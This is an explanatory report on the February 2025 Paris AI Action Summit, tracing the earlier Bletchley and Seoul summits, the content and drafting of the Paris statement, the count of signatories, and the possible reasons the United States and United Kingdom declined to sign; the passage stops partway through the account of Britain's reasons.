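# What the United States and China did at the Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

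## The Paris summit and the two that came before it

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series of AI summits that Britain started in 2023. Like the first two, it ended with a political text for governments to sign, the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" (the Paris statement). China and around 60 other countries signed it, the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2025) reported. The United States and the United Kingdom did not. US Vice President JD Vance warned other governments in his speech against working with "authoritarian regimes" on AI. A year later, at the next summit in New Delhi, China, the United States and the United Kingdom all signed the closing text.

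China did not sign the texts of the second summit, so the earlier record doesn't quite fit a reading of Paris as an exchange of places, in which China joined a process that the United States had just left.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The first summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain convened it to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the closing text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, the participants wrote that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or unintentionally. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology,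 and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The declaration lists 28 countries, including China, the United States and the United Kingdom, as well as the European Union.

None of the summits' closing texts is a treaty or has legal force. In the Bletchley declaration, the governments "affirm", "welcome", "encourage" and "resolve". The declaration sets no deadlines for action, creates no body to check what countries do afterwards, and allows each country to act according to its own circumstances and laws. Its published list is of the countries "represented", so "sign" is a loose description of what they did. A government that adds its name to such a text takes a public position that it can later drop with few consequences, and one that withholds its name escapes no duty. A signature or a refusal is therefore evidence about politics, because it shows which wording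 a government would accept and which other governments it was willing to join.

The texts did come with some practical results. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Seoul Summit*, recorded that the United States and Britain both announced AI safety institutes at Bletchley. These national bodies test advanced models and study their risks. By the second summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own.

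The second summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted together on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced two documents with different signatories, which later accounts sometimes confuse. Both texts are in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on cooperation in safety science. On the second day, the ministers of 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer Ministerial Statement, which was more specific about frontier risk than anything from Bletchley. The ministers undertook to identify thresholds beyond which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They gave two examples of dangerous capabilities, helping non-state actors to obtain chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight.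 They hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit.

| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration and annex (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |

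China is absent from the leaders' text because the hosts had invited it only to the ministerial meeting, as CSIS noted. Britain had done the same at Bletchley. China's absence from the Ministerial Statement is harder to explain, because it attended that meeting. The UK government reported in its closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, that Chinese officials, academics and companies had attended in person and that China had joined that day's discussions on safety. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), also listed China among the governments at the ministers' sessions. Neither document gives a reason for the missing signature.

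China's absence from the Seoul Ministerial Statement does not necessarily mean that it objected to the content. Brazil and Ireland, which were also on the Bletchley list, are missing too, and Chinese companies were among the 16 that signed a separate set of voluntary safety commitments in Seoul. Before Paris, the United States had endorsed all three government texts and China had endorsed one.

### France's agenda

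France renamed Britain's "AI Safety Summit" the "AI Action Summit", and "action" largely meant getting people and companies to use AI. This move away from safety was under way well before Donald Trump returned to the White House, so the new US administration did not cause it, whatever effect the administration had on the summit's outcome. In its account of the Seoul meeting, CSIS reported French officials as saying that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris, and the working groups on those topics had been meeting since the summer of 2024.

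The summit's themes were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under "trust", and Tech Policy Press observed that safety was no longer the central pillar of the event. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) listed the objectives as wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI, systems that do less harm to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance.

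The case for the new agenda was partly about fairness. In the French presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers complained that a few private companies dominated the AI market. They counted only seven countries that took part in all the major international AI initiatives, and 119 that took part in none. They wanted a public platform that would share data, open tools and training with countries that lacked them. India co-chaired both the summit and the working group on global governance. In *JD Vance says the main reason he’s attending the global AI summit*, the Associated Press reporters Corbet, Madhani and Adamson (2025) described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's co-hosting as an effort to keep the sector from becoming a battle between the United States and China.

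The other part was money. In his speech closing the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, the French president, Macron (2025), confirmed €109 billion of private investment in France, much of it for data centres. According to Corbet and colleagues, this included €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates, €20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield and €10 billion from the British firm Fluidstack. Macron called the summit a "wake-up call" for Europe, promised simpler rules, and told investors that Europe was usually too slow. His position on regulation was therefore closer to Washington's than the later American refusal might suggest. CSIS, in *France’s AI Action Summit*, similarly judged that Vance plainly agreed with Macron's turn towards opportunity, light regulation and investment.

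Frontier risk had been the reason for holding the first summit, but by the third it was one item in one of five tracks, and the liveliest discussion of it took place at side events. CSIS was right about this shift in emphasis, but it went too far in judging that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official summit documents. The French presidency's press kit has a passage on serious risks from malicious use, and the Paris statement uses the words "safe" and "secure". The organisers also planned to take stock of the safety commitments that companies had made in Seoul.

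The guest list grew along with the agenda. Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from about 30 countries, by CSIS's account, while Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. In the copy of the Paris statement that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, the "over 100 countries" are where participants of every kind came from, including companies, researchers and civil society groups, so the figure does not mean that 100 governments negotiated the closing text. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources put the number of countries at the summit at a little over 90. A photograph from the second day, published by China's State Council (2025), shows representatives of more than 30 countries and the heads of international organisations. The meeting was much broader than Bletchley, and agreement was correspondingly harder to reach.

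### The weeks before the summit

Trump took office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit opened. That day he revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms. Biden had signed the order, titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", two days before the Bletchley summit. The Seoul texts repeat the title's three adjectives, so the summit series shared its vocabulary with a policy that the new president had just revoked.

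Trump issued the replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), on 23 January. It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new goal. He also gave them 180 days to write an action plan, which put the deadline in late July. The American delegation therefore went to Paris with a declared aim but no finished plan. Its position there may reflect the new administration's instincts more than any settled policy on international governance.

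Britain had also changed government. Rishi Sunak's Conservatives, who had hosted Bletchley and co-hosted Seoul, lost power to Keir Starmer's Labour Party in July 2024. Of the three countries, only China still had the same leadership as at the time of Bletchley.

The other event in the background of the summit was the release in January of R1, a model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek. R1 is open-weight, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines. On 27 January, shares of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, fell 17%, a loss of roughly $600 billion in value (Fortune, 2025). *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek is threatening Nvidia's AI dominance* (Nolan, 2025) attributes the fall to the model's ability to run on less advanced chips, which made investors doubt how much demand there would be for Nvidia's best ones. The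 fall was better evidence of investors' alarm than of the model's quality, but that alarm mattered politically. Some members of the US Congress were already calling for limits on the use of DeepSeek on security grounds. Two weeks before the summit, it had become much harder to assume that American companies had a comfortable lead.

### Who led the delegations

Vance led the US delegation on his first foreign trip as vice president. AI was not his only concern, and perhaps not his main one. He told the news site Breitbart, in remarks that Corbet and colleagues quoted, that leaders at the summit could help end the war between Russia and Ukraine, and that his meetings in France would focus on that. He went from Paris to the Munich Security Conference.

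China sent Zhang Guoqing, whom the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping’s Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025) identifies as special representative of President Xi Jinping, member of the Communist Party's Political Bureau and vice premier of the State Council, China's cabinet. He far outranked the vice minister of science and technology who had led the delegation at Bletchley, as Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) pointed out. China sent someone more senior this time partly because Britain had kept it out of the leaders' session at Bletchley. Beijing had also committed itself early, declaring its willingness to attend in a joint statement by Xi and Macron in May 2024, before the US presidential election. Zhang's portfolio as vice premier covers industry, information technology and workplace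 safety, and Geopolitechs thought he saw AI chiefly as a tool for manufacturing.

The United Kingdom's delegation had the lowest-ranking leader of the three. According to *Refusal to sign AI declaration*, from the radio station LBC, Starmer stayed at home and Technology Secretary Peter Kyle, a cabinet minister, went in his place.

### Chronology, 10 to 12 February 2025

- **Monday 10 February.** The summit opened at the Grand Palais with a forum for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Zhang gave his speech, in which he offered Chinese cooperation on both development and security, as China's State Council reported. In Beijing the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun objected to restrictions on access to AI tools, with DeepSeek in the background. Macron closed the day with his investment figures, and the French presidency's programme then had him hosting other leaders and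 a few prominent figures from the AI field for dinner at the Élysée Palace.

- **Tuesday 11 February.** Heads of state and government met in plenary session. Vance spoke, and left before the next speaker, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, gave her remarks. His schedule also included a working lunch with Macron on Ukraine and the Middle East. Chinese institutions held a side event the same day, which GONG (2025), in *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development*, dates with a photograph. China and the other signatories put their names to the Paris statement. By late afternoon Downing Street had confirmed that Britain would not be among them, in a report that LBC, in *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), timed at 16:54.

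- **Wednesday 12 February.** A British minister defended the refusal to sign. Macron and Modi were due in Marseille to open an Indian consulate and to visit ITER, the international nuclear fusion project nearby. Zhang's trip to France, which had begun on 9 February, was due to end.

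## What the Paris statement said and what signing it meant

China signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The French presidency's press service released the statement, which is about 800 words long, on 11 February. Most of it is about access to AI and who should take part in governing it. One of its six numbered paragraphs, three sentences long, is about safety. Signing the statement did not oblige anyone to regulate anything.

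### The six paragraphs

In the first paragraph, the signatories tied their work to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and named three principles: science, solutions and policy standards. The solutions were to focus on "open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". This phrase favours open models, which would include open-weight ones such as DeepSeek's R1. But it leaves each government free to apply its own rules to them. A country could sign the statement and still censor an open model's output, or ban a foreign one from official computers.

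Paragraph 2 is about inclusion. The signatories wanted AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also stressed that developing countries need help with capacity-building, which means acquiring the skills, data and computing power to build and use AI themselves.

Paragraph 3, the longest, opens with a list of existing work on AI by the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. Six priorities follow:

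1. making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
2. keeping AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", taking international frameworks into account;
3. helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
4. encouraging uses of AI that are good for jobs and sustainable growth;
5. making AI "sustainable for people and the planet";
6. reinforcing international cooperation, to promote "coordination in international governance".

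The items on this list that mattered most afterwards were inclusion, sustainability and international governance. CSIS reported that the United States chafed at the emphasis on multilateralism and at the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The statement uses the word "diversity" twice, once about the "AI ecosystem" and once about languages. Its fourth paragraph lists "gender equality" among subjects for "global reflection".

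The signatories then described three pieces of work meant to deliver on the priorities. The largest was a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", to support shared data, models, computing power, training and audits. CSIS wrote that the signatories had agreed to launch it, but a footnote names only nine founding members: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Signing the statement did not make a country a member. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that Italy, which signed, would decide later whether to join because it did not yet have enough details. The British trade association techUK said in *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* that the summit's results included the launch of Current AI, a $400 million venture in public-interest AI.

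The other two items were about measurement. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and saw a need for a network of observatories on AI and the job market. Neither item included a target for energy use or employment.

In paragraph 4, participants "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" two United Nations bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They also called in that paragraph for reflection on issues including safety, human rights, humanitarian law, consumer protection and intellectual property.

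Paragraph 5 covers trust and safety. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which roughly means protecting the public from false or manipulated information, and to continue work on transparency. Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* welcomed the phrase "information integrity", which had been absent from the Seoul Declaration, but complained that no concrete measures came with it. The phrase was also awkward for the American administration, whose vice president used the same summit to attack European rules on "so-called misinformation".

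The statement's last paragraph lists upcoming "milestones" for following up on its commitments: a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand, the UN's AI for Good summit and the 2025 World AI Conference, which China hosts every year in Shanghai. Every signatory therefore said it was "looking forward" to a Chinese conference. The list does not include the next summit in the series, in India.

### What a signature committed a government to

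The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) classed the statement as a "non-binding instrument". The wording fits that label. The signatories "recognize", "underline", "commend", "note" and "look forward", and they describe much of the practical work in the past tense, as already discussed or launched. The word "regulation" does not appear in the text. In a separate paper, the chairs of the summit's working group on governance explained that governance covered codes of conduct, voluntary commitments and open standards as well as regulation.

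Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique was harsher. She told Davies (2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*) that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more".

The UN commitment is the closest the text comes to a promise that can be checked, and governments have kept it. At a meeting in New York in September 2025, the European Union (2025) welcomed the launch of the Global Dialogue and the decision to set up the panel. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Paris deserves only limited credit for this, because the signatories were repeating a promise from the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly had adopted in September 2024. Repeating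 it was still a real political concession for a government that disliked giving the UN a role in AI.

A footnote to the title narrows the statement further, saying that it "relates to civil applications and use of AI only", and presents this as the approach of the earlier summits. The limit excludes military AI, and a much smaller group of countries addressed AI-enabled weapons in a separate declaration. It is also odd because paragraph 4 mentions humanitarian law, which is the law of armed conflict.

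### Severe risk in Paris and at Bletchley

The word "risk" occurs more than fifteen times in the UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration and once in the Paris statement, in the phrase about information integrity. The Bletchley text is longer, but that does not explain the difference between the two on severe risk.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Paris statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
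| Frontier AI | Defined, with its own agenda for action | Not mentioned |
| Worst outcomes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Not mentioned |
| Areas of particular concern | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation | Information integrity |
| Developers' duties | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | None stated; the voluntary commitments from earlier summits are "noted" |
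| Governments' next steps | Identify shared risks, build risk-based policies, support a research network | Keep addressing risks to information integrity, continue work on transparency |

Two omissions stand out because earlier summits had left work for Paris. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready before the French summit. *Leaked*, a report in the newsletter Transformer on a draft of the statement, noted that the draft contained neither thresholds nor a plan to develop them later.

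The statement also omits the International AI Safety Report, though it mentions the UN panel, which did not yet exist. The report grew out of the Bletchley summit and came out shortly before the Paris summit. About 100 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the backing of some 30 countries. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the AI analyst Peter Wildeford complained that the organisers had pushed the report into one of many side events.

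### The drafts

The wording was nearly final by 30 January, well before the delegations arrived. A draft with that date, published by Transformer, matches the released statement almost word for word but lacks the number of countries, the list of signatories and the footnotes. The draft already mentions the World AI Conference, so the organisers did not add the reference at the last moment in return for China's signature.

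EU governments had a formal part in the drafting. According to the Council of the European Union, the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, showed drafts to a working party of member states on 14, 21 and 31 January. On 4 February the Commission submitted what it called the final version, revised after the member states' comments. All of them had approved it by the evening of 6 February.

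The next day the Council circulated a copy under the statement's own name, with "a minor update in the title" (the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025)). Its fourth paragraph has a sentence that the published statement lacks: "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." In the published version, the governments instead "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international fora where AI governance comes up. This small change replaces a claim that the signatories had done some joint work on governance with an acknowledgment that others were discussing it, which is wording diplomats use to avoid endorsing something.

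Who asked for the change is unknown. The weaker wording was already in the draft of 30 January, which makes it less likely that somebody watered the sentence down at the last minute, perhaps to win over a reluctant government. EU members may have requested the "mapping" sentence at the end of January and the organisers then dropped it, or the Council may have been circulating a different series of drafts. The Council's note does not list the revisions. The change did not persuade the United States or the United Kingdom to sign, if that was its aim.

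The mapping was described elsewhere, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper that Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry published under their own names. They had co-chaired the working group on governance, and they write that it brought together 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations over seven months. The group mapped AI governance to find gaps and overlaps. Before the summit, the French presidency had advertised this work as a way to build consensus on a global framework.

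The co-chairs described the group's discussions on making national standards and policies compatible as "inconclusive". The group also compiled a review of existing governance initiatives but did not publish it, because the review relied on organisations' own declarations and the rapporteurs felt they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check them. This may be a more ordinary reason for the missing sentence, since some governments might not have wanted to endorse a review that its own compilers could not verify, but no document confirms this either.

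The London defence think tank RUSI, in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, cited a report in The Times that the United States had stipulated that the statement should not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, blamed the American delegation for weakening the text on safety and then refusing to sign it.

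The drafts only weakly support this. The published statement mentions the environment and the UN in the same words as the January draft, so the organisers did not give way on those two points. Neither version mentions existential risk. American pressure could explain that omission only if it came before 30 January, when the Trump administration was ten days old, and the French organisers had been moving the summit away from the subject for months. The United States may well have made the demand, but on existential risk it was probably asking for something France had already done.

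### Who signed

Published counts of the signatories range from 57 to 73, mostly because people counted different things. The best list, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, has 60 entries: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* reports that the Élysée also gave a figure of 58 countries.

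The list in the French press release of 11 February has 73 numbered entries. Estonia appears twice, so the list names 57 different states. It also names six international bodies, among them the UN, the OECD and the Council of Europe, and nine other organisations, including the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. Cambodia is missing but may have signed late, since Reuters reported the Élysée as saying that more countries could still sign in the hours after the event.

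Most of the other figures come from that list. In *Expert Comment*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green put the signatories at 57 states and several international bodies. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64, which matches the list's numbering through the last intergovernmental body and counts Estonia twice.

| Count | Who gave it | What it corresponds to |
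|---|---|---|
| 57 states | Tasioulas and colleagues | Different states on the French list of 11 February |
| 58 states | Prime Minister of Canada, Deccan Chronicle | The same states plus Cambodia |
| 60 | Prime Minister of Canada | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| 61 | CSIS | "Countries and regional blocs"; one more than the Canadian list |
| 62 | RSF | No published list |
| 64 | HCAMag | French list without the nine other organisations, Estonia counted twice |
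| 73 | AI Action Summit | Every numbered entry on the French list |

The figure of 61 is unexplained. It could be a count from some point in those hours, or a mistake. The trade magazine Computer Weekly gave it as the number of countries, which is certainly wrong.

The 58 states include all 27 EU members, which had approved the text together, and 22 of the 28 countries on the original Bletchley list. The other six are the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines. Wildeford noticed the last four, which most coverage did not mention. Countries missing from the list did not necessarily refuse publicly, as the United States and the United Kingdom did.

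### The complaint that the text was empty

Many people who worked on AI safety disliked the statement before anyone had signed it. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft contained little besides "platitudes", and nothing concrete on technical research or government testing of AI systems. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, called on countries not to sign. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, described the result to Davies as "appeasing words that lack substance" and a step backwards for international collaboration. He also thought this weakness had led countries not to sign, which fits the British explanation better than the American one.

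Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement the company published. He was writing about the whole event and did not discuss the Paris statement. Amodei expected AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2030 at the latest, and possibly by 2026 or 2027. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure the danger from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI acting autonomously. None of this is in the Paris statement. But Amodei's first demand was that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI, and China could not have signed a text that included it.

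Some critics who were more concerned about harm AI was already doing were also dissatisfied. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the text did not deal adequately with real-world risks, or with the unequal terms on which smaller countries bargain with large technology companies. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that the statement did not build on earlier safety commitments and offered no way to hold companies to account.

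The organisers argued in their defence that Bletchley had been too narrow. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, said beforehand that France was "broadening the conversation" to include jobs and the environment, and that companies had already made plenty of safety commitments. She said there was no evidence "today" of the risk that AI could escape human control, and her remark about science fiction described the mood at the time of Bletchley. Transformer was therefore a little unfair to accuse her of dismissing catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence", but leaving out the risk of AI escaping human control was still a clear decision. Singh and Verdier argued for breadth more generally, saying that AI raises so many separate problems, from security to competition and the survival of languages, that governments should agree on what needs governing before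 they design a framework. In their view, public infrastructure and skills matter as much to good governance as texts do.

Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the move away from "existential threats" towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that the new institutions and their funding mattered far more than the communiqué.

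The statement's breadth does not explain its silence on severe risk, though the case for breadth is reasonable. The Bletchley Declaration was also fairly broad, covering bias, privacy, fairness, employment and help for developing countries, yet it addressed catastrophic harm and loss of control. Galissaire's explanation, that a text with so many authors sinks to the lowest common denominator, does not quite work either, because 23 of the signatory states had already accepted the Bletchley wording. Twenty-two of them, including China, were original Bletchley signatories, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. China's signature in Paris is poor evidence about its view of severe risk in either direction, since the organisers had not asked anyone to take a position on it.

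## Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

The British government gave a reason the same day it refused to sign the Paris statement, and a minister was still repeating that reason in July 2025. The Trump administration seems never to have published its reason. Specific accounts of the American objections come from unnamed officials, or from journalists and analysts who inferred them from Vice President Vance's speech.

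CSIS thought the American and British governments had "very different reasons" for not signing, although newspapers put the two refusals in the same headline, which made them look like one decision. CSIS is probably right about what each government disliked in the text, but it is less certain that Britain's objections alone would have led it to refuse.

### Washington's silence

Two days before the summit opened, an American signature still looked possible. A Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, *Trump DeepSeek in focus as nations gather at Paris AI summit* (2025), described negotiations over a non-binding text that the United States, China and other countries would sign. People involved in the summit told Reuters that such a text would be a big achievement, but would not say whether the governments disagreed about anything. The White House did not respond to a request for comment.

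On 11 February, the Reuters article *Vance tells Europeans that heavy regulation could kill AI* (Dastin and Melander) reported that the United States and Britain had stayed off the list of signatories "without saying why". Britain gave its reasons later that day, but the White House did not.

Reporters turned to Vance's speech to explain why the United States did not sign. In *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, Hallam (2025) explained the decision by quoting the vice president on excessive regulation, ideological bias and censorship. But the quoted passages are about European law and content moderation, and none of them mentions the Paris statement. The speech is good evidence of what the administration believed that week, but only indirect evidence of why it did not sign.

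The make-up of the delegation is another indirect clue. Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) cites three unnamed people, two of them close to Washington's plans. They said the administration had cancelled trips by officials of the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, including staff from the US AI Safety Institute. A spokesperson for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy confirmed that Lynne Parker, its principal deputy director, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser on AI, would go. The institute and the two departments did not immediately comment.

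The report that the institute's staff stayed at home is well sourced, though no official confirmed it. Their absence is consistent with an administration that had lost interest in safety as a summit topic. It is much weaker evidence of why the United States did not sign, because the Paris statement contained almost nothing for governments to do about testing models. The cancellations also covered two whole departments, so the administration may not have been singling out the institute.

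### Dislike of multilateral governance

The closest thing to first-hand evidence of the American objections is a Financial Times report, which Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* reproduces. An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks over the text told the newspaper that the declaration's language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. The newspaper pointed to the declaration's priority of reinforcing international cooperation to promote coordination in governance.

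This explanation comes from one unnamed official, who is not an American. An official from a signatory government might also prefer to blame an American rejection of cooperation itself rather than poor wording by the negotiators. But the explanation fits the text, which included a commitment to start two UN bodies on AI that the Americans could object to. The Times's report that Washington wanted no mention of the UN also supports it.

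The explanation also fits Trump's other decisions at the time. A Worldcrunch analysis published after the summit listed the refusal alongside his withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, his sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court and his boycott of the UN Human Rights Council. None of those decisions was about AI, but all came within weeks of his inauguration, and it would have been odd for the same government to endorse a larger UN role in a new field. The United States had accepted cooperative language at Bletchley and Seoul under Biden, so those signatures are weak evidence against this explanation.

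The administration later stated its opposition to global governance openly. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of the American speech at the New Delhi summit, though the United States endorsed that summit's closing text.

### Dislike of the vocabulary

Far more reports said the objection was to the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which are both in the statement's title. *AI summit in Paris*, from the German technology site heise, cites Politico for this. The Times report in Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* says the Trump administration opposed language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* says American officials were uneasy about the same phrase.

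The evidence is weaker than the number of these reports suggests. Several of them repeat what other outlets had written, and none names an American official who made the objection. People had also expected the objection. Days before the summit, Transformer published the leaked draft and warned that its language on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability put the American signature in doubt. After the summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in a RUSI commentary only that people "widely speculated" that this language was part of the reason. Some of the later reports may be repeating the earlier speculation as news.

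Still, the guess was sensible. The administration was hostile to diversity programmes and climate policy, and signing would have put the country's name under a title that seemed to endorse both. In the statement, "inclusive" mostly refers to poorer countries' access to AI and has little to do with the American argument about hiring and race. That distinction would not have mattered much in Washington, and the text also mentions gender equality.

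The difficulty with this explanation is that France badly wanted the American signature and could easily have changed the wording, yet the published text had the same title as the January draft. Either the organisers cared more about two adjectives than about the signature of the leading AI power, or they had reason to think that dropping the adjectives would not be enough. The Worldcrunch analysis took the second view: "The problem isn’t the language — it’s the worldview."

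The statement's vocabulary is also hard to separate from its multilateralism. "Inclusive" and "sustainable" are common terms in the UN's development goals, which the statement cites in its first paragraph, so an American official who objected to one may well have been objecting to the other. In their comment for the University of Oxford, Tasioulas and colleagues similarly suggested that some people might see "ideological bias", a phrase from Vance's speech, in both the call for inclusive AI and the call to follow international frameworks.

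### Opposition to regulation

Vance's speech, in which he stated the policy clearly, is the best evidence for this explanation. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told Dastin and Melander that the policy equates safety with regulation, and regulation with losing the opportunity. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that the speech was a complete reversal of what the Biden administration had stood for.

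According to PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025), a later Reuters story also cited a source close to the summit's organisers. The source said the organisers had expected the refusal, given Washington's resistance to strict regulation. PYMNTS's summary may not be fully reliable, since it mistakenly says Vance represented the Biden administration.

But the Paris statement contained almost nothing that an opponent of regulation would oppose. Before the summit, people involved had told Reuters that new regulation was not on the agenda and that European governments wanted to avoid rules that might slow their own companies. In Paris, von der Leyen and Macron both promised to cut red tape. The laws Vance attacked, on online content and data protection, were already in force and would have remained so whether or not he signed the statement.

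Opposition to regulation therefore explains the speech better than the refusal. It could still have contributed indirectly, if American officials feared that endorsing "international frameworks" would give European rules more influence over the rules other countries wrote. The priority of avoiding market concentration might also have bothered the American government, since American companies dominate the market, though that is a guess.

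### Unwillingness to sign beside China

The main evidence here is Vance's behaviour in Paris. On the day China signed, he warned other governments against AI deals with authoritarian regimes. The evening before, according to the Worldcrunch analysis, he had left the official dinner at the Élysée Palace just before Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing began to speak.

If Vance's walkout was a snub, it was not reserved for the Chinese, since he also left before von der Leyen and Macron spoke the next day. More importantly, negotiators had been working on a text for both powers to sign, and nothing in the reporting before the summit suggests that Washington had ruled this out. Both countries had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Hallam noted that China's signature surprised some observers, so it is unclear how long the Americans had known it was coming.

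China's presence is the weakest of the four possible causes. No official whom reporters quoted, named or unnamed, gave it as a reason. It may have made refusal easier for the Trump administration, which wanted to tell other countries to stay away from Chinese technology and so had little to gain from a joint text with Beijing.

On the evidence available in February 2025, the best explanation for the US refusal is that the Trump administration disliked multilateral governance, and that the declaration used terms officials associated with their opponents at home, which added to that dislike. They had also inherited a nearly finished text, which they could try to reopen or leave unsigned without losing anything.

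### Britain's stated reason

The British government explained its decision in stages. On Monday 10 February, after the American objections had become public, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told Politico that Britain was "in negotiations" and "engaging fully with the French", as quoted by City AM. Early on Tuesday afternoon, Downing Street, the prime minister's office, would not comment on "live" discussions, according to LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025). Starmer's spokesperson also told reporters that talks were continuing.

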